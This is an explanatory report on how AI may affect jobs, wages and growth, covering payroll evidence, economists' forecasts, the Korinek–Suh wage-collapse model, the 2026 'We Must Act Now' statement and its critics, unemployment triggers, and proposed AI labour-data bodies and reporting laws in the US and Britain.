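Company announcements are an even less reliable guide. "AI washing", which means making false or exaggerated claims about AI, is a particularly acute problem in the layoffs that companies now attribute to AI, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). A company may attribute layoffs to AI when AI has not taken over the work of the people who leave. If it hired too many people in 2021, or has lost customers, it can tell investors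 that it is modernising. Another company may be cutting jobs because its managers expect AI to do the work eventually, or because they need the money to pay for AI.

The payroll data give some reason to doubt that AI caused the layoffs attributed to it, since a large wave of AI layoffs should have raised the rate at which people in exposed occupations lose their jobs. AI may still have caused some of them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California. Counting announced layoffs could also understate AI's effect, because companies don't announce decisions not to hire graduates.

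Almost all of this evidence comes from rich countries. The United Nations panel warns that the evidence also over-represents large firms and formal jobs, so it may not apply in the countries where two-thirds of the world's workers live.

### How much growth do experts expect?

The UN panel's report sets out forecasts of AI's effect on growth that differ by a factor of ten, and they are hard to compare because they measure different things. Several are for total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that more workers and more capital cannot explain. The lowest forecast, by Daron Acemoglu, is that AI will raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.71% over ten years. Intermediate forecasts are that GDP will be 5% to 7% higher after ten years, with Goldman Sachs forecasting 7%.

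The panel's third figure comes from the survey by Karger and colleagues, in which the median economist expected productivity to grow by about 1.2% a year by 2030. The panel describes this as AI's contribution, but the economists were forecasting productivity growth from all causes, which was already 0.97% in 2025.

| Forecast | What it measures | Result | Approximate extra growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
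| Acemoglu | Productivity added by AI over ten years | Up to 0.71% | 0.07 points |
| Intermediate estimates | GDP added by AI over ten years | 5% to 7% | 0.5 to 0.7 points |
| Median economist, all things considered | Total productivity growth by 2030 | 1.2% a year | 0.2 points above 2025 |
| Median economist, if AI advances rapidly | Total productivity growth by 2030 | 2.0% a year | 1 point above 2025 |

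Read correctly, the economists' median is nearer to Acemoglu's estimate than to Goldman Sachs's.

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 forecasters with a record of accuracy, and about 400 members of the public. Only about 3% of the experts they invited completed the survey, so they reweighted the economists' answers to match the experience and location of those they had invited.

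Respondents forecast the economy in general and then under three scenarios for what AI could do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The economists gave these scenarios average probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%.

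They therefore thought substantial progress was likely, but they expected GDP to grow by 2.5% a year, about the same as in recent years. Their most common reason was that earlier technologies, such as electricity, took decades to affect productivity. They also mentioned trade wars, ageing populations, and shortages of energy and chips. Even in the rapid scenario, their median forecast for annual growth by 2050 was 3.5%. They expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55%, with AI causing roughly half of the fall, or about 10 million jobs.

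Karger and colleagues tested whether optimists and pessimists mainly disagree about how quickly AI will improve. They split the variation in long-run forecasts into two parts. The part *between* scenarios reflects different views on how far AI will advance, and the part *within* scenarios is what remains when everyone assumes the same advance. Suppose two economists both expect growth of 2% if AI advances slowly and 6% if it advances rapidly, but give different odds on rapid progress. Their whole disagreement is between scenarios. If they agree on the odds but one expects 2% growth in the rapid scenario and the other expects 6%, their disagreement is within scenarios.

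Most of the disagreement was within scenarios, meaning that experts who imagined the same AI progress still expected very different economies. Even clear proof that AI was advancing rapidly would therefore leave most of the argument about jobs and growth unresolved. This result is limited, however, because the scenarios describe what AI can do but not how quickly firms adopt it, so disagreement about adoption counts as disagreement within a scenario. "Rapid" is also a broad category, and two experts who assume it may imagine AI systems with different abilities.

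The odds are somewhat dated because the survey closed in February 2026, and the strongest models have since improved at programming and mathematics faster than the slow scenario implies. The forecasts for rapid progress are probably more relevant now, but the economists disagreed most about those forecasts.

### How wages could rise and then collapse

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) uses a mathematical model to examine what would happen to wages as AI approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the paper defines as the ability to perform every task that people can. The model produces some of the most dramatic figures in the debate.

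They divide all work into small tasks and assume the economy needs every one of them. The tasks are complements, so doing more of one does not make up for a shortage of another. People can do any task, while machines can do only those below a certain level of complexity. As technology improves, that level rises, and so does *Φ*, the share of tasks machines can do.

With the degree of complementarity that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, output while workers are scarce is:

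*Y* = *A* / [*Φ*²/*K* + (1 − *Φ*)²/*L*]

*K*, *L* and *A* again stand for capital, labour and technology. The table shows what happens when *A* and *L* are 1, *K* is 10 and only *Φ* changes. The last row uses the simpler formula that applies once workers are no longer scarce.

| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
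| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

At first, automation is good for workers. Capital is plentiful and labour is scarce, so the supply of labour limits production. When machines take over half the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half. Output more than triples, and wages rise almost as much because production still depends on the human tasks.

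Wages peak when machines can do about 70% of tasks. After that, the same number of people share fewer and fewer tasks, and each extra worker adds less. Output continues to rise, but more of it goes to the owners of capital. Wages would have more than quadrupled just before they began to fall, so the fall would have been hard to predict from wages alone.

The decline ends when *Φ* reaches *K*/(*K* + *L*), which is 10/11, or about 91%, in this example. By then, so few tasks need people that workers are no longer scarce. Some of them go back to tasks that machines can also do, and they earn only what a machine would earn for the same work. The wage equals *A*, and output is *A*(*K* + *L*).

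The labour share is then *L*/(*K* + *L*), or 1/11. It falls towards zero afterwards, because people build more machines while the number of workers stays the same. If capital grows from 10 to 100, the labour share drops to about 1%. The wage doesn't drop any further, though, and workers earn what they earned before any automation, in an economy that is now about a hundred times larger.

The United Nations panel reports that in this model wages fall sharply once machines can do about 80% of tasks. This finding seems to come from one example, which has ten times as much capital as labour and tasks that are harder to substitute for one another. In that example, wages fall by about 85%, starting when machines can do around 83% of tasks. If capital and labour were equal, workers would stop being scarce when machines could do 50% of tasks. The model therefore gives no fixed percentage for governments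 to watch.

In reality, capital would grow while automation was under way, and this would help workers by making them scarce again. Korinek and Suh describe the result as a race between automation and investment, and simulate four versions of it:

- If machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, output and wages both grow, at about the pace of the past century.
- If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up.
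- If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three.
- If AI automates many tasks quickly but leaves a long tail of difficult ones, wages collapse and then start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

The most important assumption is whether machines will eventually be able to do every task. If they will, wages collapse however much people save and invest. If there are always some tasks that only people can do, wages can rise forever, provided automation is slow enough. With the values used in the simulations, this means that the share of such tasks must shrink by less than 18% a year.

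Korinek and Suh also assume that innovation never creates truly new tasks, and that a new job such as writing prompts for AI just recombines old tasks like reading and evaluating. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, by contrast, new tasks can protect the labour share. The historical evidence so far supports Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, since roughly 60% of Americans employed in 2018 had jobs that did not exist in 1940. But during that period, machines could not learn the new jobs as quickly as people could.

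Other changes to the model can make the outcome for wages better or worse. If society reserves enough jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests, wages can keep growing even after machines are able to do every task. If AI also speeds up research, *A* rises and wages rise with it. If production depends on something in fixed supply, such as certain minerals, wages eventually fall to the machine's level even when some tasks always need people. The model also has a single household that owns all the capital and does all the work, so nobody in it becomes poor when wages collapse. In a real economy, the effect on people without capital would depend on who owned the machines and how governments taxed them.

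### What weak effects today can tell us

Even if AI already saves some workers an hour a day, economists can barely see the effect in national productivity figures. One explanation is the productivity J-curve, an idea developed by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. Firms have to train staff, reorganise work and prepare their data before they can benefit from a major new technology. This takes time and money, but the statistics mostly do not count the result as output, so measured productivity stagnates or even falls before it rises.

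Suppose a translation firm's employees spend a tenth of their time for a year setting up an AI system and learning to check its work. They translate 10% less in the same hours, so the firm looks less productive. It has built something valuable, but its measured productivity doesn't reflect this until the employees start to translate more in later years.

Computers also took time to raise measured productivity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that they were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate that information technology added about 0.65 percentage points a year to American productivity growth in the late 1990s. Humlum and Vestergaard see signs of the same early stage in Denmark, where employers are paying for training and oversight but earnings and hours have changed little.

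AI had not caused mass unemployment in the United States by June 2026, and chatbots had not noticeably raised or lowered the average Danish user's pay by the end of 2024. These findings are much weaker evidence about 2030. The J-curve means that a powerful technology can look disappointing for years. A technology with little long-term benefit would look the same at this stage, because firms also spend money on training for tools that turn out not to be worth it.

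Steady wages are just as hard to interpret, because in Korinek and Suh's model, wages stay steady or rise in the early years whether workers continue to prosper or their pay later collapses.

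## Should governments act before the disruption is visible?

The evidence so far fits both a mild transition and a severe one, so governments have to decide when to act without knowing which is coming. On 13 July 2026, four researchers published "We Must Act Now", a statement urging governments not to wait. The organisers were the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal and Anton Korinek, and Tom Cunningham of METR, which evaluates AI models. Korinek was on leave from the University of Virginia to lead research on the economics of transformative AI at Anthropic, according to *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy* (Buie-Moltz, 2026).

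### What the economists signed

The statement makes three claims. The first is that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years. The second is that this could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, with risks such as large-scale job displacement and benefits such as higher living standards. The third is that economists, policymakers and technology leaders must therefore act now to understand the economics and to build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer AI towards complementing people.

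More than 200 people initially signed the statement, including 16 Nobel laureates. Within days the list was approaching 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*, with signatories from Paul Krugman on the left to Tyler Cowen on the right. ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) reported that Yoshua Bengio and executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed. In Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), Korinek gave the main reason for haste. He said steam, electricity and computers gave societies decades to adapt, but AI may give them only a few years, so "waiting for certainty means arriving too late."

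Such different people could agree on the statement partly because it commits them to so little. Its forecasts are worded with "may" and "could", so someone who thinks mass displacement unlikely can still sign. A month earlier, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), the *Wall Street Journal* had asked 16 leading economists about AI's net effect on jobs. Half expected no net effect, five expected losses and three expected gains. The statement also names no policy and does not specify who would do the steering. Guggenheim's *AI's Economic Reckoning* (2026) reports that Mordecai Kurz, a Stanford economist who signed the statement, called it too weak because it sets no principle for governments to follow.

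Others refused to sign. Noah Smith, who writes the economics blog Noahpinion, did not want to lend his name to whatever proposals the organisers might publish later. Andrew McAfee, Brynjolfsson's long-time co-author, agreed that AI would bring shocks and that economists should study them, but in *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* he rewrote the letter's ending to call for governments to build the capabilities "to respond quickly and effectively". He would let companies build what they like and have governments prepare for the results, rather than try to steer AI development as the signatories want.

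### Cochrane's objection and Acemoglu's reply

John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, objected that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing". He wrote that he was glad nobody had steered the development of the steam engine, and that the people who steered nuclear power "destroyed it".

Cochrane made the case at more length on a podcast from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Economists normally expect anyone who proposes a regulation to identify a market failure, in which private choices lead to a bad result overall, and to show that the regulation would correct it. Cochrane thinks the signatories did neither. He expects AI to create more jobs than it destroys, as earlier machines did, and thinks governments can react if problems appear. He argues that if they act sooner, established companies and professions will use the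 rules to keep out competitors.

Daron Acemoglu, who signed only after helping to revise the text, argues that leaving AI alone is not neutral because companies already steer it when they pursue artificial general intelligence, which he calls "in all but name, an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work". In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) answer Cochrane's question about market failures. They argue that firms and developers have the wrong incentives, that a widespread ideology favours automation, and that technology is path-dependent, so early investment in replacing workers makes it harder to change direction later.

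*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes a different failure. A firm that replaces an employee keeps the whole saving, but the employee was also a customer. If a hundred identical firms serve the same town, the firm loses only a hundredth of what that person used to spend, and the other 99 lose the rest. Each firm therefore automates more than is good for firms as a group, and any firm would lose profit by stopping alone. This is a market failure, but the model assumes that all firms and all workers are alike, and it can't be used to estimate how large the effect would be in a real economy. The effect also occurs only if the people who receive the savings spend less than the workers did.

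Cochrane's other demand, that the regulation should work, is harder to meet. Smith points out that James Watt could not have predicted most uses of steam power in 1765. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern AI, expected it to replace radiologists within a few years, but radiologists' hiring and pay rose sharply. If inventors cannot tell whether a technology will replace workers or help them, a panel of officials is unlikely to do better.

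This is a strong argument against approving or rejecting individual technologies, but governments can also steer technology by changing prices. Anthropic's economic policy framework (2026) notes that effective American tax rates on labour are substantially higher than those on capital. The government therefore already encourages firms to buy machines instead of hiring people. It could narrow the gap between the two rates without guessing which inventions will complement workers. Tax reform is one of the nine policy directions that Acemoglu and colleagues consider.

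### Do the historical comparisons hold?

Cochrane is right that no official designed the steam engine, but the British government still intervened. Parliament protected Watt from rivals by extending his patent until 1800, and in 1812 it made breaking textile machinery punishable by death. Later governments limited working hours in factories. In the United States, Congress required inspections of steamboat boilers after a series of explosions. Governments mostly dealt with the consequences of steam power as they appeared, which supports Cochrane on timing, but many workers suffered before help arrived.

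Cochrane acknowledges in his own example of textiles that skilled weavers lost wages to power looms even as the industry hired many more people. Wages in Britain stagnated for much of the early Industrial Revolution, and Acemoglu argues that the later gains depended on political reform, organised labour and a change in the direction of technology. He makes a similar case about the past 40 years of digital technology in *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn't Have To* (2026). The history of steam suggests that work does return, but that some people's working lives end before it does.

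The nuclear comparison is weaker. Regulators restricted reactors because they feared accidents and radiation, not to protect coal miners' jobs, so the example is a warning about safety rules. Researchers still disagree about how much of the industry's decline came from regulation and how much from high interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand. The American government had also helped create the industry, through military reactor programmes and a legal limit on what operators would pay after an accident. Cochrane accepts that government support for new technology sometimes works, and calls the advance orders for mRNA vaccines a great example.

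This history does not refute Korinek's argument about speed. Acemoglu told Guggenheim that AI could do 10% of jobs within a decade, and that the disruption would be "huge". Spread evenly, that is 1% of jobs a year, while American employers already lay off or dismiss about 1% of their workers every month. At that pace, the losses would hit some occupations hard, but governments would have time to notice and respond. If AI could instead do most office work within three years, a government that waited for clear evidence might still be drafting its law after most of the losses had happened.

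### The evidence dilemma in safety and in economics

In the evidence dilemma, acting too late and acting too early can both have lasting effects. Waiting could "make mitigation impossible" if AI's capabilities suddenly jumped, according to an early edition of the *International AI Safety Report* quoted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work. But the consequences of being wrong are different in safety and in economics.

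Some safety harms are permanent. Nobody can undo the deaths from an engineered pandemic, and a developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) cannot recall the copies. Many cyberattacks do less lasting damage, since a company can usually restore its systems. Economic harm is mostly easier to repair, because a government can replace lost income months later. But it cannot easily give a graduate back the years in which she would have learned a profession, and research has found that people who start work in a recession earn less for about a decade. *The AI Layoff Trap* adds that firms' investments in AI are largely irreversible, so if a government acts late, firms may already have reorganised around AI.

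Safety harm can occur in a day, while unemployment usually builds up over months. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) therefore recommends that security risks be evaluated before a model's release, but that labour policy wait for measurable effects on jobs, wages and productivity. This argument depends on disruption taking years. If AI quickly automated a broad range of office work, retraining and job changes might not be enough, because comparable new jobs might not appear in time.

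The downside of acting early depends on the measure. A pre-release test delays a developer by a few weeks. Rules that make it expensive to dismiss workers could do more damage. Cochrane argues that employers hire fewer people when they cannot easily dismiss them. Since AI's clearest effect so far may be on the hiring of young people, such rules could hurt the group they were supposed to help. By contrast, *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) calls it a "low-risk, high-reward option" for Britain to build systems that can expand assistance quickly. Those systems will be useful in the next recession even if AI causes no wave of unemployment.

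Calls for more evidence can also be a delaying tactic. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes how they helped to hold up action on tobacco around 1965 and on fossil fuels around 1985. It concludes that the first aim of regulation should be to produce evidence about AI's risks. The comparison with tobacco only partly fits, because the evidence that smoking kills was already strong by 1965, whereas good studies of AI and jobs still disagree. Cochrane sees no shortage of economists studying AI. That may be true, but they depend on data from private companies, and adding more economists would not change that.

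### How a trigger works

A trigger is a rule that switches a policy on when a published indicator passes a set level. Legislators agree on the policy in advance, but it costs little until then. Triggers are a compromise between Cochrane's advice to wait and Korinek's warning about arriving too late, and they fit McAfee's version of the statement well. Alex Bores, a New York politician who was running for federal office, proposed an "AI dividend" that would start paying people if AI displaced enough workers. His team called it "an insurance policy", according to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026). OpenAI has also proposed triggers.

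A hypothetical country has 100 million people in the labour force and 4% unemployment. Its parliament passes a law that extends unemployment benefits once the unemployment rate averages 6% over three months. The averaging prevents a strike or a sampling error from triggering the extension. In January, AI begins raising the rate by 0.4 percentage points a month.

| Month | Unemployment rate | Three-month average | What happens |
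|---|---|---|---|
| April | 5.6% | 5.2% | Nothing yet |
| May | 6.0% | 5.6% | The monthly rate reaches 6% |
| June | 6.4% | 6.0% | The average reaches 6% |
| July | 6.8% | 6.4% | Statisticians publish the June figure |
| August | 7.2% | 6.8% | The first extra payments go out |

Unemployment grows by another 1.2 million people in the three months between the rate reaching 6% and the first payment. The delay matters more in a faster crisis. If the rate rose by a point a month, it would already be 9% when the first payments went out.

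Lowering the threshold to 5% would start payments in June instead of August, but it would also cause more false alarms. In the United States, unemployment stayed above 5% from mid-2008 to mid-2015 for reasons that had nothing to do with AI, and even a 6% threshold would have been crossed in both 2008 and 2020. False alarms hardly matter for unemployment benefits, since people who lose their jobs in a banking crisis need money too. They matter much more if the trigger switches on a tax on AI or a limit on its use, because the government would then be treating the wrong cause.

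Anthropic's framework uses unemployment as its main trigger. It calls for preparation at about 5%, expanded income support and rules that slow the pace of displacement at about 10%, and new taxes and forms of redistribution once the rate exceeds "historical peaks". But unemployment can reach these levels without AI. The American rate has reached 10% three times since the Second World War, in the early 1980s, in 2009 and in 2020, and AI caused none of those rises. The top threshold is also vague, because the historical peak could mean almost 15%, as in 2020, or about 25%, as in the Great Depression.

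### What an unemployment trigger would miss

AI could do serious harm without moving the unemployment rate much. Suppose 3 million of the hypothetical country's workers are aged 22 to 25 and in occupations where AI can do much of the work. If their employment fell by 19%, the size of the gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in American payroll data, 570,000 fewer of them would have jobs. Even if all 570,000 counted as unemployed, the national rate would rise only from 4% to about 4.6%. In practice it would rise by less, since some would take other jobs and others would stay at university or stop looking for work.

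Even if the trigger did fire, it might not help them. Americans generally need about 12 months of sufficient earnings to qualify for unemployment insurance, as Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* explains, so a law that lets people claim for longer would not help a graduate who has never found a job.

An unemployment trigger can also miss falling wages. In Korinek and Suh's model, everyone has work throughout, so pay could fall by three-quarters without setting off the trigger. Anthropic recognises that pay and job quality can erode while people keep their jobs, and recommends that governments also watch wages, underemployment, labour force participation and labour's share of national income.

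Bores's plan relies on several of these other signals. According to Citizens Union's *AI Is Moving Fast*, payments would start after a sustained fall in labour force participation, a squeeze on wages in affected sectors, or a rapid rise in productivity without matching job growth. But participation also falls when a population ages, and someone has to decide which sectors count as affected. *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the economist Torsten Slok compared five measures of exposure to AI and found that they disagree most about the jobs people most want to flag, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers.

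A trigger based on youth hiring would catch the problem that the unemployment rate misses, but something other than AI might set it off. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) finds that prospects in exposed occupations were already getting worse before the chatbot's release. A 2022 change in American tax rules may be one cause, but nobody has properly tested this. The international evidence is also mixed. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites a study of 110 economies in which online job postings in exposed occupations fell relative to those in other occupations after ChatGPT appeared, but it also cites studies that found no distinct drop in junior hiring.

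The American record suggests Bores is optimistic in presenting triggers as a way to take the decision away from politicians. Since 1970, a programme called Extended Benefits has lengthened unemployment insurance when a state's unemployment is high. Anthropic notes that the programme's triggers can fire late and unevenly, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions on top of it.

Legislators also need a rule for ending the policy. Ending it when unemployment falls back below the threshold could be premature, because the rate also falls when people give up looking for work. Anthropic distinguishes a temporary shock from a lasting drop in demand for human labour, and warns that some measures suited to the first could make the second worse by tying income more closely to employment. In the early months, the unemployment figures might look the same in both cases.

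Some measures cannot wait for a trigger because they take too long to work. Anthropic proposes investment accounts for all Americans and argues that they must start before disruption is visible. At a 5% annual return, $1,000 grows to about $2,650 in 20 years but only $1,280 in five, so accounts opened during a crisis would do little to help people through it. Payment systems also need work in advance, since many American states struggled to process unemployment claims during the pandemic.

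California has started by looking for early signs of disruption. In May 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order that gave state agencies 90 days to report on early indicators and the labour agency 180 days to recommend policies, according to the Daily Journal. By late June, the state had released a report and a database to track the labour market, according to the California Governor's Office (2026). The order also asked officials to consider worker ownership and subsidised jobs. Cochrane was unimpressed by the order and called these ideas old proposals in search of a new justification.

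## Who would measure AI's economic effects?

A trigger depends on someone publishing the right indicator in time. In August 2026 Keith Sonderling, the acting American labour secretary, admitted that "the government does not have the data" on how AI is affecting jobs, according to Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026). The United States and Britain have both created bodies to collect this data, but neither can require companies to provide it. A few American states now ask employers whether AI played a part in mass layoffs. New York has asked since March 2025, and no employer has yet answered yes.

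### What official statistics miss

National surveys are good at counting the unemployed but too small to follow single occupations. If one worker in 2,000 is a translator, a survey of 60,000 workers would include about 30 translators. If a fifth of the country's translators then lost their jobs, the next year's survey would include about 24, but chance alone can easily produce a difference of six. Statisticians can pool several years of answers, which is slow, or combine translators with writers and editors, which hides any change specific to translators.

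Survey response rates have also plummeted at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces America's job figures, according to Axios. The bureau has lost some public trust too, which Sonderling blames on a large downward revision of job growth that it released after the 2024 election. In 2025 President Trump fired the bureau's commissioner, accusing her without evidence of rigging the data. Economists from across the political spectrum warned that such interference could undermine confidence in the figures.

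Even a perfect count of jobs would miss changes within them. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, gives the example of a warehouse where robots start to move the goods while people still pick, pack and check them. The workers keep their occupation, so employment figures don't change, and the first effects may appear in pay or hours. Similarly, a translator who now spends the day correcting AI drafts is still counted as a translator. If she moves into a new kind of work, it may have no occupational code for years, because the American government revises its list of occupations only about once a decade.

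Official surveys also contain little on how firms use AI. A firm that tells the Census Bureau it uses AI may have one employee with a chatbot or a whole department of agents. Researchers often estimate exposure instead, meaning the share of tasks that AI could affect. According to *Annual Report 2025* (2026) from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, language models could directly affect 17% of the tasks in the average American company, but 47% if companies partly build the models into the software their staff use. Which figure is more accurate depends on how far companies have done this, which statisticians barely measure.

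Poorer countries have much less data to work with, because payroll and tax records leave out informal work, which is how most people there earn a living. The United Nations panel says most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, so their governments would also struggle to judge which jobs a new model might affect.

### A hub in Washington and an institute in London

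Several bodies and rules are meant to fill these gaps.

| Body or rule | What it covers | Must companies take part? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Workforce Hub | Jobs, skills, AI use and productivity | No | Partners named, findings promised |
| Britain's AI Economics Institute | Productivity, labour markets and growth | No | Data agreements with companies |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Layoffs, hires, unfilled posts and retraining due to AI | Yes | Before Congress |
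| Workforce Transparency Act | What people use AI products for | No | Before Congress |
| New York layoff notices | Whether automation contributed | Unclear | No notice has cited AI |
| California layoff notices | Whether AI or automation was a substantial cause | Yes | Not yet in force |

Trump's AI Action Plan directed the Labor Department to set up a research hub on AI and work. In late April 2026 the launch was still months away, according to FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026). The U.S. Department of Labor's *AI Workforce Hub* page describes an "R&D lab" that will combine public and private data, and names 41 founding partners, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Walmart. It gives no budget, staff numbers or findings, though Sonderling has said the findings will be public. A bill called the AI Workforce Prepare Act would write the hub into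 law and have the department recruit about 20 AI experts, FedScoop reported.

The partners' data may well be new. A department official said many of the companies had never shared such information with the federal government, according to CDO Magazine's *Labor Department to Launch AI Workforce Hub With New Economic Data Insights* (2026). But The Conference Board's *The Department of Labor and AI Data Sharing*, a briefing from a business membership organisation, warns that firms making the most sensitive workforce changes may decline to take part. If firms that have replaced staff with AI stay away, the hub will find that AI replaces few people. Sonderling already expects AI mainly to assist workers and create new jobs, so outside researchers will need the underlying data to check such a finding.

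The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) found that existing research left many important policy questions without clear answers. The Future of Work Unit, launched the same day, was meant to get better data. By June it had become part of the AI Economics Institute, chaired by Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate who wrote the case for "pro-worker" AI with Acemoglu and Autor.

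The AI Economics Institute does research but does not set policy. More than 20 large companies, including BT and EDF, have agreed to share data on how they use AI at work, and LinkedIn provides data on skills and hiring. The institute is also exploring what data it could get from the tax authority and the national statistics office. Tax records would probably be more useful than the company agreements, because they cover nearly every employee and no employer can opt out. The paper that introduced the institute promises "a focused team" without giving its size or budget. It also says the institute will publish "selected analysis", so the government could withhold the rest.

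### Asking employers whether AI cost jobs

State laws require large employers to give notice before mass layoffs. In March 2025, New York added a question to its form asking whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. An employer that answers yes must name the technology. In roughly the first year, more than 160 companies filed notices and none blamed AI or automation, according to the National Law Review. Giella (2026) reported in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* that still no company had done so by December 2026.

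Employers cite AI much more often in public announcements. Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that counts announced job cuts, found that American employers attributed 142,393 of them to AI between January and November 2026. That was 21% of all cuts, and well over twice the number at the same point in 2025. The two counts cover different employers, so they do not necessarily contradict each other. But a company may credit AI in public to impress investors, and it gains nothing by ticking a box on a government form, so neither count is good evidence of how many people AI has replaced.

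California's new law is unlikely to do much better. Governor Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it applies when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff "in whole or in substantial part", according to GovBuddy's *SB 951*. New York has a lower threshold, asking only whether automation contributed, yet no employer there has said that it did. California's maximum penalty for failing to give proper notice remains $500 a day. The law does add a quarterly public summary and a state study of AI's effects on hiring. Giella says it takes effect in July 2027, while KQED's *California Will Soon Require Employers to State It Plainly* gives 1 January. A similar rule took effect in Connecticut in October 2026.

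Layoff notices also leave out hiring, which provides the best evidence of an effect on young workers. New York's legislature tried to address this in June 2026 by passing a bill that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). In late August, its sponsors were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

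U.S. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the federal version, the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), in November 2025. Listed companies and federal agencies would report every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many vacated posts they had decided not to fill. The Labor Department could extend the duty to large private companies. Companies would have to report within 30 days of the end of the quarter, and the department would have to publish the results within 60 days of the same date. A layoff on 2 January might not appear in the figures until the end of May.

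The count of unfilled posts is the most useful part of the bill, but it covers only posts that someone held in the previous quarter. Suppose a bank hires 50 graduates every autumn, promotes them the following spring, and then decides that AI will let it hire only 20 the next autumn. The other 30 posts had been empty since spring, which is more than a quarter, so the bank would not have to report them.

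The bill also counts only changes "substantially due to" AI, a phrase it does not define, and it sets no penalty for wrong answers. A translation firm might lose a large customer, buy an AI system to cut costs and then dismiss four people. Its managers could honestly attribute the dismissals to the lost customer or to AI. The Conference Board doubts that better data would settle such cases. Statisticians might learn more if they asked firms for facts, such as the number of translators they employ and the amount they spend on AI, and then worked out the causes themselves.

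### What AI companies know about their users

AI companies have the fastest information on how people use their products. Anthropic started the Anthropic Economic Index in February 2025. It uses software to match conversations with Claude to a standard American list of work tasks. In the first edition, people worked with Claude on the task in 57% of conversations and handed the task over in 43%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used this distinction from the Index in their payroll study, which is a good example of what such data can add.

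Anthropic's usage data cannot show what happens to anybody's job. If translation requests to Claude doubled, translators might be using it to work faster, their former customers might be using it instead of hiring them, or students might be using it for homework. People might also have switched from ChatGPT, in which case total use of AI would not have changed. Anthropic decides which conversations to include, how to classify them and when to publish, and it could stop at any time. It has also proposed the indicators that should trigger new economic policies, so governments that relied on its index would be getting both the measurements and the policy advice from one company.

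Pooling data from several companies would solve part of this. Warner and Ted Budd, a Republican, proposed this in the U.S. Senate's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would let AI companies and their business customers send the Labor Department summaries of what people use AI for, split by state and age group, and the department would put the results in a public database. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, praised the bill's voluntary approach, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026).

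The approach would limit what the government and outside researchers could learn. Companies could not submit trade secrets, data on particular employers, or anything that their contracts or privacy policies promise to protect. Since companies write those policies, they would largely decide what the government could see. The data would be at least 91 days old, and federal agencies could not hold a company's refusal to take part against it. The public database also could not reveal which company had supplied which data. If recorded use of AI for translation suddenly fell by a third, an outside researcher could not tell whether people had stopped using AI to translate or one large company had stopped taking part.

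One modest but useful provision of the bill would set up a working group to publish better data on age and occupation together, which researchers need to study young workers in jobs exposed to AI.

### Linking AI use to jobs and pay

GovAI researchers proposed a broader system in a paper for the Foundation for American Innovation's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* (2025), addressed to the planned federal hub. It has four parts:

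- AI developers would share anonymous usage data in a standard form.
- Payroll and hiring platforms would share data on employment, pay and vacancies.
- Federal surveys would ask workers about their use of AI and firms about their spending on it.
- A committee of independent economists would analyse the combined data and publish regular forecasts.

Researchers could link data on AI use to data on hiring and wages. If people in one occupation start handing far more of their tasks to AI, researchers could check whether hiring and wages then fall in that occupation compared with others. They wouldn't need to ask managers why someone lost a job.

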